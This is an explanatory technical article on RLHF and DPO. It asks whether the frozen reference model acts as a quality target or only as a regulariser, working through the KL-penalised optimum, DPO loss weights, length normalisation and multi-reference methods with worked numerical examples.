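# Is the reference model in RLHF a quality target or only a regulariser? Evidence on where the fine-tuning signal comes from

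## What is a reference model, and what does the dispute about it concern?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By then the model can write fluent text, because it has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. But fluent answers are not always the ones people prefer, so developers collect comparisons in which a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same question, then adjust the model to favour answers like the marked ones. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some versions now involve no reinforcement learning and little human feedback.

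Most versions of RLHF also keep a second model, the reference model, in memory. Its weights, the numbers that training would normally adjust, stay frozen. The training objective includes a penalty that grows as the model being trained moves away from the reference model.

Researchers disagree about what the reference model contributes to training. It may act as a quality target, passing its good properties to the model being trained. Or it may be only a regulariser, which keeps training stable and within bounds but carries no information about what a good answer is. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) argued for the second view in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*. They fine-tuned a small model against seven different references, found that the choice among them mattered little, and proposed that the reference serves mainly as "a check on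 grammatical coherence".

### From comparisons to a fine-tuned model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer $y$ gives the probability of the whole answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

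*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the now-standard RLHF sequence. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers trained GPT-3 on example answers from human labelers. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for all later steps.

The next step is to collect comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to the earlier model GPT-2 and asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations of a text, because people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Even these choices are noisy, and on two of the tasks the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Later datasets usually contain preference pairs, with a chosen answer, $y^+$, and a rejected answer,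 $y^-$.

From these pairs the developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula is also a fairly strong assumption about people. Suppose they prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. As Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy*, Bradley-Terry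 then fixes the probability that they prefer A to C at about 0.778, whatever they would actually choose.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference. The second term is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To estimate it, one samples answers from the policy, takes the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference, and averages. The true value is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ converts this quantity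 into units of reward. If the policy gives an answer ten times the probability that the reference gives it, the difference of logarithms is about 2.3, and at $\beta = 0.1$ that answer costs 0.23 units of reward. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer.

The KL divergence, often called a "KL distance", is not a true distance, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. In the direction that RLHF uses, it gives the most weight to answers that the policy produces often but the reference model would almost never produce.

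The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. It was trained on a limited range of answers, and outside that range it may give high scores to poor text, which the policy will then learn to write. Practitioners call this over-optimisation. Lambert lists symptoms including repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer.

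*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still uses the reference. Roughly, it rewards the policy for favouring the chosen answer over the rejected one by more than the reference does. Wu and Echarghaoui used a variant of DPO, and the method is still in use. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a DPO stage with more than 200,000 preference pairs and a fixed reference.

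Other kinds of fine-tuning have moved away from the reference model. In *Lecture 10* of a course based on his book, Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, which are trained to use software tools, contain no KL penalty to a reference model. He adds that a reward from a program that verifies the answer is much less prone to over-optimisation than one from a learned reward model. The dispute therefore matters most where human or model preferences are the only guide to quality.

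### One model in three jobs

In the 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used a single language model in three ways. They sampled from it the continuations that labelers compared, at least in the first round, started training the policy from a copy of it, and used its probabilities as the reference in the penalty. Later pipelines often use the SFT model in the same three ways, so it is easy to credit the reference with an effect that may come from the sampled data or the policy's starting point.

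The starting model determines what the policy can do before it is trained on any pairs, and a short training run may leave most of that in place. The reference is the model from which departures are penalised. The source of the answers determines what the labels compare. If a weak model wrote both answers in every pair, the labels record which weak answers people dislike least.

Public datasets have made preference data somewhat less dependent on the model being trained. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two SFT models, one built on Mistral 7B and one on Llama-2-7B, on the same 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. In their standard set-up, however, each SFT model still served as both the starting model and the reference.

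This overlap is the main difficulty in interpreting the evidence, because most experiments change two of the three jobs at once. A developer who swaps in a better SFT model gets both a better starting model and a better reference, so if the policy improves, it is unclear which of them helped. Iterative training schemes have the same problem with the reference and the answers, because they renew both as the policy improves. Even replacing only the reference has a side effect. The KL penalty is zero at the first step when the reference is a copy of the starting model, but a different reference pulls the policy towards it from the start.

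### What each reading predicts

The quality-target reading is the natural reason to use several references. Hung Le and colleagues devised one such method, multi-reference preference optimization, which Wu and Echarghaoui set out to improve. The original method keeps the policy near a weighted mixture of models to draw on the strengths of each, and in theory it should be most useful for transferring the abilities of large models to a small one. If the quality-target reading is right, a better reference should produce a policy that is better in the same respects. For example, a reference that is strong at mathematics but weak on safety should improve the policy's mathematics but not its safety.

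A related argument is that the reference may limit how good the policy can become. The reference is usually the SFT model that the developer wants to improve on, and the objective penalises every departure from it. Liu, Liu and Cohan raise this possibility, which is one reason they asked whether a stronger reference would do better.

If the reference model is only a regulariser, any fluent reference should do about equally well, and the strength of the penalty for moving away from it should matter more than which model it is. Wu and Echarghaoui compare the reference to the zero in ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty that draws the coefficients towards zero. The data determine the coefficients, and the penalty stops them from becoming too large. Analysts put their effort into choosing the strength of the penalty, and they don't regard zero as a promising estimate.

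The analogy is helpful, but it exaggerates the difference between the two readings. Zero contains no information about the problem, whereas a language model that writes coherent English contains a great deal. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation, and explicitly relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Staying on topic takes more than grammar, and a reference model that strayed off topic could hardly have supplied it. So a regulariser of this sort does pass on some properties of the reference model, and the useful question is which ones.

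The regulariser reading's prediction is also easier to confirm by accident, because both readings predict similar policies when the reference models in an experiment are about equally good at the task. Wu and Echarghaoui acknowledge that their reference models generally performed comparably and that larger differences might change the result.

### Three claims in one

Their conclusion combines three statements, and one can be false while the others hold.

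1. The reference keeps the policy's text coherent. Testing this requires weakening the pull, or removing the reference, and then looking at what the policy writes.
2. The reference passes on no task-specific qualities worth copying. Here the experimenter has to vary the quality of the reference while the starting model and the preference pairs stay the same.
3. Most of the fine-tuning signal comes from the preference data. This calls for changes to the data under a fixed reference, and also for some way of dividing an improvement into shares, since "most" is a statement about proportions.

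A reference could prevent gibberish and still teach the policy something about mathematics, which would make the first statement true and the second false. The data could also supply most of the improvement while the reference supplied a smaller but worthwhile part. The wording of the third statement varies within the paper, which attributes "the vast majority" of the signal to the preference data in its discussion of results but only "the majority" in its conclusion. Wu and Echarghaoui fairly describe the coherence claim as something they "postulate" on the basis of their results.

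### How researchers measure a better policy

This literature mainly uses two measures. The first is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which a model, given the prompt, assigns the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Both answers already exist, so the model generates no text. Random guessing scores 50%.

Length complicates the comparison because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. Many researchers therefore divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, which can change which answer scores higher. For example, a ten-token answer with a log-probability of −20 is more probable as a whole than a forty-token answer with −60, but the longer answer scores higher per token, at −1.5 against −2. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured Zephyr-7B-DPO,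 an openly available chat model, at 54% with the adjustment and 42% without it. They also warn that nobody knows how to sample text from the length-adjusted probabilities, so the adjusted score may have little practical meaning. Wu and Echarghaoui nevertheless relied on the adjusted score.

A similar-sounding figure, reward accuracy, is the share of answer pairs for which training has raised the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the reference, by more than that of the rejected one. It can be much higher than ranking accuracy for the same model. In one of the Mistral runs by Liu, Liu and Cohan, reward accuracy was 71.8% and the policy's ranking accuracy was 49.5%.

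The second measure, the win rate, does use generated text. It is how often a judge prefers the policy's output to that of a fixed comparison model. The usual test is AlpacaEval 2, in which the policy and GPT-4 Turbo both respond to 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the policy's answer, and the score is the average of these probabilities.

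Judges of this kind favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias by telling the comparison model either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the first instruction and 64.3% with the second. The paper corrects for length with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. After this correction, the same two instructions gave 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a model whose length-controlled win rate still ranged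 from 23% to 29% depending on the length the prompt asked for, so a gap of two or three points between policies is weak evidence unless their answers are of similar length.

Ranking accuracy and win rate can diverge. Chen and colleagues tracked both while training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO. Both rose while the policy was close to the reference, but as it moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Zhang and Ranganath prove, under two conditions that they think any sensible measure should meet, that only a form of win rate accounts for both people's preferences and how likely the model is to write each answer. Ranking accuracy does not, because its pairs may consist of answers the policy would rarely produce. It also cannot detect incoherent writing, since a model could learn to rank other people's answers correctly and still write badly itself. A test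 of the coherence claim therefore has to include text the policy generated.

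## What does the mathematics say the reference contributes?

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and the reference model is one of its two factors, so in theory the reference always shapes the result. DPO starts from the same solution, but its loss uses only one number from the reference for each preference pair. Under some settings, that number hardly affects training.

### The best policy under the penalty

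Take a single prompt $x$, and suppose the policy could be any probability distribution over answers. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so the reward and the penalty fit inside one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

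The right-hand side moves the reward inside the logarithm. The denominator there is almost a probability distribution, except that its values need not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, corrects this and defines

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, maximising the objective means minimising the KL divergence to $\pi^*$. That divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives this derivation in an appendix and cites earlier work for the result.

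Two KL divergences appear here, and they are easy to confuse. The penalty measures how far the policy lies from the reference, but the objective as a whole pulls the policy towards the product of the reference and the exponentiated reward. The pull of each factor is clearest in the odds between two answers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}$$

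If the reference gives $a$ ten times the probability of $b$, then $b$ needs a reward about $2.3\beta$ higher than $a$'s for the optimal policy to give them equal probability.

When $\beta$ is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every answer, so the best policy is almost the same as the reference. As $\beta$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward, and the reference mainly determines how probability is split among answers that tie for it. The reference could also rule out an answer by giving it zero probability, but language models give every string of tokens a nonzero probability.

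### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one good, one curt and one gibberish. The reward model mistakenly scores the gibberish highest. Reference A usually gives the curt answer, and reference B usually gives the good one. At $\beta = 1$ with reference A, the good answer has weight $0.2 \times e^1 = 0.544$, the curt answer $0.799 \times e^0 = 0.799$, and the gibberish $0.001 \times e^2 = 0.007$. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.35, gives the optimal policy's probabilities. The numbers are invented, and those in the table are rounded.

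| Answer | Reward | Reference A | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.1 | Reference B | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.200 | 0.403 | 0.009 | 0.600 | 0.801 | 0.027 |
| Curt | 0 | 0.799 | 0.592 | under 0.001 | 0.399 | 0.196 | under 0.001 |
| Gibberish | 2 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.991 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.973 |

At $\beta = 1$ the better reference produces a much better policy, and both references keep gibberish below 1% despite its high reward. The reference therefore acts as both a quality target and a check on coherence, through the same factor. At $\beta = 0.1$ the mistaken reward dominates and the choice of reference barely matters, so the reference serves neither role.

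A weak pull toward the reference can still produce a good policy. If the reward model had correctly scored the gibberish at −2, the good answer would get more than 99.9% of the probability at $\beta = 0.1$ under either reference. So at a small $\beta$ the two references are nearly interchangeable, whether the reward is right or wrong, and the reward determines whether the policy is excellent or useless.

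The example probably understates how well a reference blocks gibberish, because real answers have many tokens and their log-probabilities add up. Suppose that under the reference a fluent 50-token answer averages −1 per token and a nonsensical one averages −10. The gap is 450, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the nonsensical answer needs 45 more units of reward to offset it. Two fluent answers of different quality might be only 5 apart, which half a unit of reward would offset. This gives some support to Wu and Echarghaoui's view that the reference is mainly a check on coherence, but the same term also separates fluent answers of different quality, only less strongly.

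It also means that changing the reference is equivalent to changing the reward. Replacing reference A with reference B has the same effect on the best policy as keeping A and adding

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_B(y \mid x)}{\pi_A(y \mid x)}$$

to the reward of each answer. In the example, at $\beta = 1$, this adds 1.10 for the good answer, subtracts 0.69 for the curt one, and leaves the gibberish alone. At $\beta = 0.1$ the adjustments are a tenth as large. The solution therefore contains no separate channel for "signal from the reference". A preference built into the reference and the same preference expressed in the reward are interchangeable, at an exchange rate set by $\beta$.

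### Is the reference a prior?

Bayesian inference combines a prior distribution with evidence to give a posterior distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the reference as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior.

At $\beta = 1$ this reading can be taken quite literally. If no reward is above zero, $e^r$ can stand for the probability that an answer is acceptable. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example meets this condition without changing the best policy, because the shift cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Under the mistaken rewards, the probability of being acceptable is then 1 for gibberish, 0.37 for the good answer and 0.14 for the curt one. Bayes' rule with reference A as the prior gives the good answer its posterior probability of 0.403. Korbak and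 colleagues also show that the RLHF objective is a lower bound on the log-probability that an answer drawn from the prior is acceptable. Maximising such a bound is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior.

They support this reading by noting that, without the KL penalty, the best policy always produces the highest-reward answer, or chooses among answers tied for first. They call this distribution collapse and consider it undesirable even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They add that reinforcement learning without the KL penalty tends to produce degenerate text, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence to a target distribution work well without any reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF works because of the target distribution rather than because it maximises reward.

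Critics doubt that the prior contributes so much. If developers want the best answer, an ideal policy would give it every time, and if they want variety, they can reward it directly. Staying close to the original distribution would then be a convenient shortcut that keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing too fast for the reward model to stay accurate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, already limits the size of each update, and with careful tuning this limit might make the penalty unnecessary. Defenders reply that people may never be able to judge complicated answers reliably, in which case staying close to existing text gives lasting protection against a policy that exploits their mistakes.

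Both sides accept the formula but disagree about whether $\pi^*$ is what a developer should want, which depends on how far the developer trusts the reward. Calling the reference a prior doesn't settle whether it is a quality target, because a prior can contain a lot of information or almost none. Ridge regression, the analogy Wu and Echarghaoui use, can also be read as Bayesian, with a prior centred on zero.

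The analogy fails as data accumulates. In ridge regression, each new observation adds to the data term while the penalty stays the same, so the prior gradually loses its influence. In RLHF, more comparisons improve the estimate of the reward but don't change $\beta$, which the developer sets. Even with unlimited comparisons, the best policy contains the reference as a full factor. The Bayesian reading doesn't determine how much weight that factor should have, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little guidance on choosing an experiment's settings. It also doesn't explain why reward in one set of RLHF experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

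### From the solution to the DPO loss

DPO uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that would be best for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and making the recorded choices as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

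$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y^+) - h_\theta(y^-)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $h_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer. The role of the reference is easier to see with the terms regrouped. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, define a policy margin and a reference margin:

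$$\Delta_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x), \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$$

The loss for a pair is then $-\log \sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. It depends on the reference only through the reference margin, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes this margin as a constant offset for each example, since it stays the same while the policy changes.

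The DPO loss depends on the reference model only through its margin on each training pair, which is the difference between the log-probabilities it gives the two answers. If one reference gives them log-probabilities of −50 and −53, and another gives them −500 and −503, both margins are 3 and the loss is the same, even though both answers are extremely improbable under the second reference. Two references with the same margins on every training pair are therefore interchangeable in DPO, even if one of them generates nonsense.

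The formula also explains why the same policy can have very different reward and ranking accuracies. Reward accuracy counts the pairs with $\Delta_\theta > \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and ranking accuracy counts those with $\Delta_\theta > 0$. If the reference strongly favours the rejected answer, the policy can improve substantially on the reference and still rank the pair wrongly.

Mathematically, the reference sets no absolute limit on how good the policy can become. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that any reference that gives every answer some probability can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. A poor reference means that some good policies take more reward to reach, but it doesn't rule any of them out.

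### The reference margin as a weight

Training follows the gradient, which shows how each pair changes the policy. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \underbrace{\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \Delta_\theta)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\; \underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction}} \Big]$$

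The direction of a DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and depends only on the pair and the current policy. The reference affects the update's weight, a number between 0 and 1. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls the reference a "data weight adjuster" and builds a training method on the idea.

In the usual set-up the policy begins as a copy of the reference, so the two margins are equal, every pair has a weight of 0.5, and the reference has no influence on the first update. As training continues, pairs on which the policy has moved ahead of the reference lose weight. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's weight falls to 0.05 once its policy margin exceeds its reference margin by 30. DPO regularises through this weighting, which seems to be useful. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a version without the weights could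 make the model degenerate.

A reference that differs from the starting model changes the weights from the first step. A pair gets more weight if the reference agrees with the label more strongly than the policy does, and less if the reference disagrees with the label. Yuan and colleagues consider this loss of weight a fault, which they call premature satisfaction. In their example, $\beta$ is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin is −1. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but the weight is only 0.119 because the policy margin is already higher than the reference margin. They also found that about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs had a negative reference margin even when the reference had already been through preference training.

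How serious this is depends heavily on $\beta$. With the same margins and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight would be 0.45, close to the usual starting value. A low weight can also help when a label is wrong, because a reference that correctly assigns higher probability to the response labelled as worse reduces the harm from that label. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy, which ignores the reference on pairs where it conflicts with the label, may amplify this kind of noise. A good reference could therefore improve the policy by filtering the data, without the policy imitating its outputs.

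The reference can affect what the policy learns as well as how fast it learns. An update adds together the directions from many pairs, so the reference can change the overall direction by changing the pairs' weights. Suppose two people disagree about the same two answers, so that the pair enters the data once in each order. The two directions are exact opposites, and with equal weights they cancel. Now suppose the policy gives both answers equal probability, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reference has a margin of 30 in favour of one answer. The copy that labels this answer as preferred has a weight of 0.95, and the other copy has a weight of 0.05. The policy therefore moves towards this answer until its own margin is also 30, even though the labels contributed no net information.

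Few datasets contain exact contradictions, but many contain partial ones. If some pairs favour detailed answers and others favour short ones, a reference that tends to give detailed answers will shift the policy towards detail. This is how the reference factor in $\pi^*$ enters a policy that learns only from pairs. But the weights are always positive, so the reference can't reverse the direction of any pair or add a direction that no pair contains. For example, a reference that is good at mathematics has no direct way to improve the policy's mathematics if none of the pairs involves mathematics.

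### Text outside the preference pairs

Reinforcement learning and DPO target the same optimum but evaluate the reference on different text. In reinforcement learning, the penalty is computed on the policy's own answers, so if they turn into gibberish, the reference gives them a very low probability and the penalty rises.

Offline DPO, the usual kind, trains on a fixed set of pairs and generates nothing. The reference margins can't change during training, so developers can calculate them in advance. For its DPO runs, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computed the reference log-probabilities for all pairs before the first update and kept no separate reference model during training.

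*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as implicitly built into the DPO loss. That is true of the optimum, but the loss does not measure the KL divergence on text the policy generates. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers both start with a log-probability of −100. Training could raise the chosen answer to −80 and leave the rejected one at −100, or it could lower the chosen answer to −110 and the rejected one to −130. The margin is 20 in both cases, so the loss is the same. In the second case both answers become less probable, and the loss does not restrict which other text gains the probability they lost. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that DPO tended to lower token probabilities in general.

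This complicates the idea of the reference as a check on coherence. The reference provides that check directly in reinforcement learning, but in offline DPO it can restrain the policy only by reducing the weight of pairs the policy has already learned. It has no effect on nonsense that appears in none of the pairs. If the policy remains coherent, that is probably partly because the starting model was fluent and the number of updates was modest.

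### Beta and the length of answers

Dividing log-probabilities by the length of the answer has a large effect on the weights. Wu and Echarghaoui do this in all their experiments, replacing each log-ratio in the loss with

$$\frac{1}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, explains the motive. Summed over an answer, the margin grows with the number of tokens, so when two answers differ in length the reward gap partly reflects length instead of quality. The same is true of the reference margin. In ordinary DPO a long chosen answer may have a negative reference margin simply because it is long, and the reference then reduces the pair's weight for a reason that has nothing to do with merit.

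Normalisation removes that distortion, but it also shrinks the margins. For two pairs in which every answer has 100 tokens and the policy margin is 0, reference margins of +30 and −30 over the whole answer become +0.3 and −0.3 per token.

| Margin used in the loss | β | Reference margins | Weights of the two pairs | Ratio of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.1 | +30 and −30 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 20 to 1 |
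| Per token | 0.1 | +0.3 and −0.3 | 0.5075 and 0.4925 | 1.03 to 1 |
| Per token | 5 | +0.3 and −0.3 | 0.82 and 0.18 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Per token | 10 | +0.3 and −0.3 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 20 to 1 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the reference nearly eliminates one pair's contribution to the training signal when margins are computed over whole answers. It has almost no effect when margins are computed per token, even though the references, pairs and $\beta$ are the same.

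*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies $\beta$ by a typical answer length to undo the shrinkage. The two versions of the reward difference are then equal when both answers have exactly that length. For 100-token answers, a per-token $\beta$ of 0.1 corresponds to an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.001, so matching an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.1 takes a per-token $\beta$ of 10.

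Other researchers also use a larger $\beta$ with length-normalised losses. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly released models, used a $\beta$ of 0.1 in an ordinary DPO run and 5 in the final length-normalised ones. *Limite 1B* also uses 5, as does the length-normalised run in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) raises $\beta$ to 2 in its normalised comparison, on the grounds that normalisation effectively reduces it. Yuan and colleagues searched over 0.01 and 0.1 for ordinary losses and over 2 and 10 for normalised ones.

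A comparison of references under length-normalised DPO is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $\beta$. The choice of reference can meaningfully affect the policy when $\beta$ is 5 or 10, but at 0.1 the references would look nearly interchangeable regardless of quality, because they would barely affect the loss.

### The optimum and a short training run

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes where training would end with a perfectly flexible policy, plenty of data and unlimited time. At that point, the policy margin on each pair equals the reference margin plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$, so it includes the reference margin in full.

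An actual run may stop far short of this. Suppose people choose one answer over another 75% of the time, which under Bradley-Terry is a reward difference of about 1.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy margin must end up 11 above the reference margin. For a 100-token answer, that is a modest change of about 0.11 per token. With a length-normalised loss and the same $\beta$, the margin must rise by 11 for every token, or 1,100 over the answer, which no short run will approach. If training moved the per-token margin by 0.5, the pair's weight would fall only from 0.5 to about 0.49, and the policy would be close to what equal weights would have produced.

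Under those conditions, the policy depends mainly on its starting point, the pairs, and the number and size of the updates. Policies trained against very different references can end up similar even though the optimal policies for those references are far apart. Finding no difference between references in such a run is therefore weak evidence about what they could have contributed.

Longer training doesn't necessarily bring the policy to $\pi^*$ either. The argument assumes that the data show how often people prefer each answer, but most datasets record only one verdict per pair. If the policy is flexible enough to fit every verdict, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow and never reaches a minimum. Liu, Liu and Cohan note a related weakness, that DPO tends to neglect the KL constraint and overfit. So the reference matters most when $\beta$ is large enough for differences between references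 to have a noticeable effect, and when training lasts long enough for the weights to spread apart but ends before the policy memorises the labels.

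## What did the experiment behind the coherence claim do and find?

Wu and Echarghaoui wanted to improve a method that uses several reference models at once, and they ran ordinary single-reference DPO as a baseline. The baseline performed best in almost every comparison. They offered the coherence claim to explain that result, but they had not set out to study what a reference model contributes.

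### Several references in one penalty

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, replaced the single KL penalty with a weighted sum, one term for each of $K$ references:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_k\big), \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

They considered the exact solution too difficult and solved a lower bound instead. Its best policy has the usual form, with a harmonic mixture of the references in place of the single one:

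$$\tilde{\pi}(y \mid x) = \Big(\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}\Big)^{-1}$$

Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* that an exact solution does exist. Because the weights add up to one, the weighted sum of penalties is the average, over the policy's answers, of $\log \pi_\theta - \sum_k \alpha_k \log \pi_k$. The second term is the logarithm of the product $\prod_k \pi_k^{\alpha_k}$. Dividing this product by its sum over all answers gives a probability distribution called the geometric mixture. The weighted sum then equals a single KL penalty towards that mixture, plus a constant that the policy can't affect, so in theory several references are equivalent to one composite reference.

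DPO uses only the reference margin, which is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The geometric mixture's margin is the weighted average of the individual references' margins. Suppose reference A gives the chosen and rejected answers log-probabilities of −100 and −110, while reference B gives them −300 and −290. The margins are +10 and −10, so with equal weights the geometric mixture has a margin of 0. The harmonic mixture has a margin of about −10, because the reference that assigns the text the lowest probability dominates the sum. B therefore determines the margin, even though it models this kind of text less well than A.

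Gaps of this size are realistic, as Le and colleagues report that models from different families can differ by hundreds of units on the same input, enough to destabilise training. They therefore clip the log-probabilities of every extra reference to a narrow band around those of the first reference, which is also the starting model. With their usual setting, the band in this example is 5% wide on each side. B's −300 becomes −105 and its −290 becomes −115.5, so its margin changes from −10 to +10.5 and now has the same sign as A's. Clipping makes training stable, but when a second reference's log-probabilities fall outside the band, it can replace that reference's margin with a slightly exaggerated copy of the first one's.

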